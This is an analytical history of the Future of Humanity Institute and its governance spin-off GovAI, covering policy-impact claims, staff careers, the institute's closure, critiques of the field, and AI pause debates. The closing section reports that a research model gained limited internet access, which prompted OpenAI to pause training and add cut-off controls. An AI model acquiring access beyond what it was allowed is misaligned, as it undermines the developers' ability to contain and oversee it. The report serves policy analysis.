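British universities have a financial reason to describe this kind of advice as generously as they can. Every few years the Research Excellence Framework (REF) grades their research, and public funding depends on the results. Part of the grade is for effects outside academia, which departments describe in short case studies. *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, an earlier REF case study on FHI's work, claimed "considerable impact on policy" and supported it with Bostrom's advisory roles, public lectures and interviews, which show that people wanted to hear from him but not that a policy changed.

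*AI*, the University of Oxford's case study for 2021, is more specific and easier to check. Its summary states that *Superintelligence* reached more than seven million people online. The figures further down total seven million views of Bostrom's talk, with 4.8 million on the TED website and 2.2 million on YouTube, but some people must have watched twice or stopped after a minute. The case study dates Cotton-Barratt's testimony to 24 March 2016, two days after the inquiry opened. FHI's own review dates it to April and May, which is much more likely.

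A larger weakness in the claims about Parliament is that some of the recommendations might have been made without FHI. Bostrom gave evidence to a House of Lords committee in October 2017, and the committee later recommended more money for doctoral places in AI. It also wanted applicants for research grants to show that they understood how others might misuse their work. The recommendation about misuse sounds like FHI, but almost any university witness would have supported more doctoral funding. A parliamentary group on AI quoted Dafoe's view that AI was both a national and an international issue, then recommended looking at it in both ways, which it might have done without his evidence. None of the case study's examples is a law, and it reports only that the proposed commission was recommended.

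The case study is more convincing about FHI's influence on funding. Open Philanthropy had committed almost $115 million since 2015 to reducing the risks of advanced AI, and its chief executive named *Superintelligence* as one of the things that had persuaded him the subject was important. A statement from Open Philanthropy called FHI an "invaluable pioneer and thought partner". Open Philanthropy was also FHI's main funder by then, so it had some reason to praise its own choice. But its chief executive had publicly explained his change of mind in 2016, before the large grants to FHI and four years before the case study. Although the case study was written to claim influence on policy, its best evidence is for field-building.

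### A campaign from the same summer

In July 2015, the month it announced SAIRC's grant, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding each time. The letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, had signed it by the time it appeared. Musk and Stephen Hawking also signed.

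Many AI researchers were willing to ask publicly for a ban, which is a problem for the idea that any campaign would have driven them away. The charity that organised the letter also went on funding technical research and holding conferences that researchers attended. FHI could likewise have supported a specific demand without giving up its seminars, if it had found one it believed in.

The results are harder to compare. A coalition of charities had been campaigning since 2013, and diplomats had begun to discuss the weapons in Geneva in 2014, both before the letter. In December 2016 governments agreed to set up a formal group of experts. Progress was slow, and in late 2026 governments were still working on rules and had not agreed on a ban, but nobody knows what they would have done without the pressure. By 2018 the campaigners had formal talks under way, while Leung's team was still deciding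 what to recommend.

The weapons campaign also had an easier task. Its supporters could describe what they wanted to ban, and governments had already used an international forum on inhumane weapons to ban blinding lasers in the 1990s. Superintelligence had no agreed definition that a treaty could use and no forum of its own. Most of the researchers who signed did not build weapons, so a ban would hardly have affected them, whereas a law to slow down general AI would have restricted their own work. Nobody asked them in 2015 whether they would support such a law. More than a thousand employees of AI companies called for a way to slow down together in July 2026, after they had seen what their systems could do.

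## What became of the centre, its people and its strategy, 2017–2026

SAIRC's work on strategy soon expanded beyond what its grant covered. Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 and set up the Governance of AI Program, which became FHI's largest team. The team left Oxford University in 2021 and is now the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank that had about forty staff at the end of 2025. FHI stayed at the university and closed in April 2024, after years of conflict with the Faculty of Philosophy.

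### From Oxford programme to London think tank

The new programme finished more policy work than SAIRC had. The workshop on how criminals and hostile states might use AI, which SAIRC's staff were still planning in 2016, led to a 2018 report that Sandberg calls influential. That year Jeffrey Ding also published a study of China's AI capabilities that corrected several common beliefs about China's rivalry with the United States. Cullen O'Keefe and others later proposed a "windfall clause", a version of Bostrom's 2014 common good principle that AI companies could sign, promising in advance to share any enormous profits.

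By 2019 the group, then called the Center for the Governance of AI, was also advising governments and industry. It reported that its researchers had spoken at events involving the German foreign office, the European Commission, the House of Lords and the US Congress, though these talks don't show that the researchers changed any policy.

FHI and GovAI describe the field's origins differently. Sandberg writes that in 2017 the field acquired "a name, a plan, and a home at FHI". GovAI now says that it began at Yale in 2016 and later became an academic centre at Oxford, and its short history does not mention FHI. Flynn, who worked for FHI, had helped Dafoe start the Yale group, so both organisations can fairly claim some of the credit.

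They also disagree about why the team left. According to Sandberg, it wanted to escape the Faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. GovAI said in its 2021 announcement that Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind. The centre could keep its status at the university only if he held both posts, which Oxford would not allow. GovAI also said that a nonprofit would have much less administration, and that most of the group's members already worked elsewhere. But Dafoe had praised Oxford as a "rich intellectual environment" in GovAI's *Annual Report 2020*. The bureaucracy probably made leaving more attractive, but the DeepMind job seems to have determined the timing.

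One reader of the announcement pointed out that GovAI would be studying how governments might regulate AI companies while one of its leaders worked for one. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the relevant decision, and later said it was not accepting money from private companies. By the end of the year, Ben Garfinkel had become acting director and Dafoe president.

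GovAI has since grown far beyond what SAIRC could have funded with its budget of about $500,000 a year for two universities. It spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost double its 2024 spending, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It received 18,000 applications that year and took 81 people on its three-month fellowships, though the director's introduction gives the number as 74. About 60 per cent of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing.

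The research has become more specific as well. In 2014 FHI's policy brief put a price on technological catastrophe in general, using a risk estimate from people at its own conference. In December 2025 Luca Righetti of GovAI estimated what one particular AI capability would add to the risk of bioterrorism. He supposed that AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker would cause an epidemic might then rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent, which he valued at 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. These figures imply an average death toll of:

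12,000 ÷ (0.0100 − 0.0015) ≈ 1.4 million per epidemic

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the report and reached similar central estimates, but all were very uncertain. A company or regulator can still use a figure like this to decide how much a safeguard is worth, which would have been hard with the 2014 sum.

Some GovAI staff now help to write rules. Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair for the European Union's code of practice for the riskiest general-purpose models while it was being drafted. The code explains how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. Other staff advise companies on their safety frameworks, in which developers state what level of risk they will not accept. GovAI has also proposed a flexible British regulator for advanced AI. But it is not a campaign group, and in 2021 it said that in its policy work it had seldom judged whether there should be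 more or less regulation.

GovAI stayed in Oxford for four years after leaving the university. In April 2025 it moved its British office to London, apparently because being near government officials had become more useful. It now also has an office in Washington.

### Into companies and government

Both of the researchers FHI hired for SAIRC became the "hirable safety experts" that Bostrom had hoped for in 2015.

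Jan Leike went to DeepMind in 2016. The next year he and other researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce what they prefer. Ough notes that every major language model now relies on the method. FHI deserves only a little credit for it, since Leike spent less than a year there. He later led alignment research at OpenAI. In May 2024 he resigned, complaining publicly that the company had put new products ahead of safety, and moved to Anthropic.

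Miles Brundage joined OpenAI in 2018 and eventually advised it on how ready it was for AGI. He left in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024), he wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading laboratory, nor the world was ready for AGI. He also wanted more freedom to publish. In January 2026 he launched an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

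Dafoe has stayed in industry, and Longterm Wiki lists him as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance at Google DeepMind. He also helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate.

Jade Leung, who had once admitted that FHI's governance team had no firm advice for governments, followed the route Flynn had recommended into government. By November 2025 she was the British prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Her career is good evidence for Flynn's idea that researchers should build their skills and then be in government when those skills are needed.

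These people's influence inside companies is harder to judge. Leike and Brundage both left OpenAI unconvinced that it was taking enough care. Two members of GovAI's first advisory board, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, also sat on OpenAI's board. In November 2023 they and two other directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but could not keep him out against the wishes of employees and investors.

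### The price of the university home

FHI was largest just before the pandemic, when it had around 40 staff. Open Philanthropy had given it £13.3 million in 2018, and the donation that funded this grant was then the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. FHI left a large part of the money unspent. According to Sandberg, the Faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring, and in 2020 it stopped FHI from hiring or raising funds.

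An FHI administrator invented a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. That was how many it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it.

The delays affected research too. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) describes a project led by Jan Kulveit that forecast the spread of Covid-19 during the first wave. Kulveit wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn countries about a second wave. A donor offered the money, but part of it would have paid outside software engineers, and the university's procedures made the grant too difficult to accept, so the expansion never happened.

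By June 2022 FHI was back to its 2017 staff numbers. Its leaders considered appointing a chief executive to run it while Bostrom directed the research. They also discussed joining an Oxford college, moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving the university, as GovAI had done. FHI's arrangement with the university no longer worked, but many staff were reluctant to leave because they valued the connection with Oxford, which had brought it opportunities in 2011.

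In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty. Former colleagues put much of the blame on FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed it in its early years, wrote that "FHI constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When he arrived in 2011, his colleagues saw the Faculty's head administrator as the man who blocked everything. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting the administrator monthly and found that FHI could do nearly all it wanted if it followed the right procedure. He thought Bostrom was right to defend FHI's intellectual independence but wrong to fight so many rules that didn't affect that independence.

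Some of the offences were trivial. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without risk assessments. FHI once bought a guest a SIM card and forgot to cancel it, leaving the Faculty to pay the monthly bill.

Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. He had built up the Research Scholars Programme, which brought promising young researchers to FHI for two years. In his resignation letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said he delegated poorly, communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter eventually reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought it well meant but told Ough that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

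Sandberg accepts part of this criticism. He writes that FHI invested too little in university politics, misjudged several messages to other parts of Oxford, and was slow to replace its informal structure as it grew.

In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for an email from 1996 in which he had used a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. He had learned that a critic, Émile Torres, was about to release it. Oxford suspended him for several months while it investigated. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. Later that year the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

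Oxford has said little in public about its reasons for closing FHI. It told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and made the decision "after such consideration". It also recognised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field". Bostrom says that the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. Chris Timpson, who chaired the Faculty from 2018, declined to comment, so nearly all the detailed accounts come from FHI's side.

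The evidence does not suggest that Oxford objected to what FHI studied. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similar questions in a more conventional way, outlived FHI in the same faculty. Sandberg's simplest explanation for the closure, in a comment quoted in the LessWrong post *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, is that FHI "did not fit in with the surrounding administrative culture". That had been true since 2005, but it mattered much more once FHI was larger than the faculty that housed it and its donors wanted it to grow quickly. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.

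### Did the book encourage the race?

*Superintelligence* warned of a race to build powerful AI, and some of its admirers later ran companies in that race. Ough suggests that chief executives such as Altman might have been less aware of AGI's power if Bostrom had described it less vividly.

There is some evidence for this. Altman praised the book early in 2015 and helped to found OpenAI that December. In a May 2015 email to Musk, which became public through their later lawsuit, he wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Bostrom also thought that somebody would eventually build superintelligence, but this led him to recommend cooperation rather than a competitor to Google. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, whose warnings were even starker than Bostrom's, had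 been "critical in the decision to start openai".

The case against Bostrom's influence is mostly about timing. DeepMind's founders started the company in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014, months before Bostrom's book appeared. Neural networks had already made striking progress in recognising images, and large companies would have wanted the technology for commercial reasons whatever Bostrom wrote. Altman also does not mention Bostrom in his email, so it shows only that Altman was reasoning in a similar way soon after reading Bostrom.

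The book probably had more effect on who entered the race and when than on whether there would be a race. A second well-funded laboratory still mattered, because extra competitors usually raise the risk in FHI's race model. Bostrom told Ough that it was too early to say whether FHI's overall effect had been good.

### Too late to politics?

Another complaint is that people worried about AI spent too long on research and private advice. Katja Grace, who worked in the field, made this complaint in December 2022 in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She thought her colleagues had dismissed the idea of slowing AI without examining it properly. She pointed out that societies often hold back from valuable technologies, such as human cloning and some kinds of medical research. She also questioned whether developers were in an arms race, since no one gains by being first to build a machine that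 is likely to kill everyone, including its builders.

Three months later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose it if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading laboratory stopped. Musk also signed, although he had set up an AI company, xAI, that month.

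Grace's criticism is fair when applied to FHI's analysis. FHI had spent years studying races, openness and the order in which technologies are developed, and it could have studied how to slow AI without campaigning for a slowdown. If it had, the organisers of the 2023 letter might have had worked-out answers about what to measure and who would inspect the laboratories.

An earlier campaign may not have succeeded. Most people first used a powerful language model after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, weeks before Grace's essay. Governments then moved quickly, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park a year later. Some of the people Britain needed were available because FHI and similar groups had trained them.

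In 2022 Flynn ran for the US Congress in Oregon, and a committee funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary by a wide margin. His defeat suggests that donors' money could not make up for a lack of local support, but it is weak evidence of how voters would have responded to AI, because he campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics.

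### Donors and assumptions

Other critics object to the field that FHI helped build, regardless of its tactics. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues describe a community that sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that its moral convictions and claims to knowledge reinforce each other, and that its members carry both into companies and government.

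Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was FHI's largest funder and still supports GovAI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supports GovAI. Much of that fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, who paid for the start of CSER. A young researcher could rely on the same few donors for a fellowship, a job and a first paper, and would have little reason to question the donors' priorities.

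The field is no longer as closed as this suggests. Former GovAI fellows have worked for the US Senate, the Heritage Foundation and the Tony Blair Institute, which differ in political outlook. Bengio had a long career outside this community and doubted in 2015 that machine intelligence could rise so quickly, but he later came to fear it. A few donors may have decided which questions people studied first, but their influence can't explain why so many independent scientists later found the danger plausible.

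In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Torres trace the goal of building AGI to a group of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority. Torres is a former supporter of longtermism. The two argue that these movements have roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that talk of safety helps companies avoid responsibility for harm they are already doing. They also argue that researchers should build tools for specific tasks instead of AGI, because engineers cannot properly test a system with no defined purpose.

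FHI did have a historical link to transhumanism, since Bostrom and Sandberg both belonged to the movement, and the 1996 email made the charge of prejudice easier to believe. But an idea's history doesn't determine whether it is true. The point about testing is more useful because it does not depend on anyone's motives. It is also partly consistent with Bostrom's 2016 warning that developers can easily fool themselves about how safe their systems are.

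Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, told Ough that much of FHI's research was poor and might have made global risk harder to understand. She objects to dividing existential risk into separate subjects such as AI and pandemics, and would rather study the institutions and incentives that produce many dangers at once. In factory farming, for example, a few companies earn the profits while everybody shares the risk of new diseases. FHI researchers usually replied that such work was valid but unlikely to bring results soon, especially from a small institute. That was a reasonable basis for assigning scarce staff in 2012, but it is less convincing now that the field has far more money and competition between companies is so central to the problem.

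### Pausing in practice

Bostrom has recently proposed milder measures than a long halt. He told Ough in 2024 that there had been "no fundamental shift" in his thinking since *Superintelligence*. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he suggested that companies build AGI under government safety rules and open their shares to investors around the world. In 2014 he had imagined an extremely secure international project. By 2025 he thought shared ownership would be more practical if AGI was close, though it would mainly benefit people who already had money to invest.

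In his 2026 paper on timing, he allows for a short pause just before full deployment, when researchers could study the actual system instead of guessing about it. But he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. As he had argued in 2016, a leader with close rivals would risk being overtaken if it stopped alone.

A recent case shows that shorter stops are possible. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company resumed work with new precautions. Frontier training now has no live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

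OpenAI therefore had the technical means to stop and a strong enough reason to do so, even under intense competition. That counts against the view that no company in a race can ever pause. But it stopped for eleven days, about 6 per cent of the six months the 2023 letter had asked for, and a company can stop for that long without falling behind its competitors. OpenAI was also responding to a specific failure in its own systems.

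OpenAI's pause makes the kind of delay that Bostrom's arguments always allowed look more practical, at least where a developer has found a specific fault that it can fix. It does not answer his 2014 doubts about relinquishment, which concerned a permanent, worldwide ban. A longer halt would need rivals to stop together and have a way to check on one another, and the pause tested neither.
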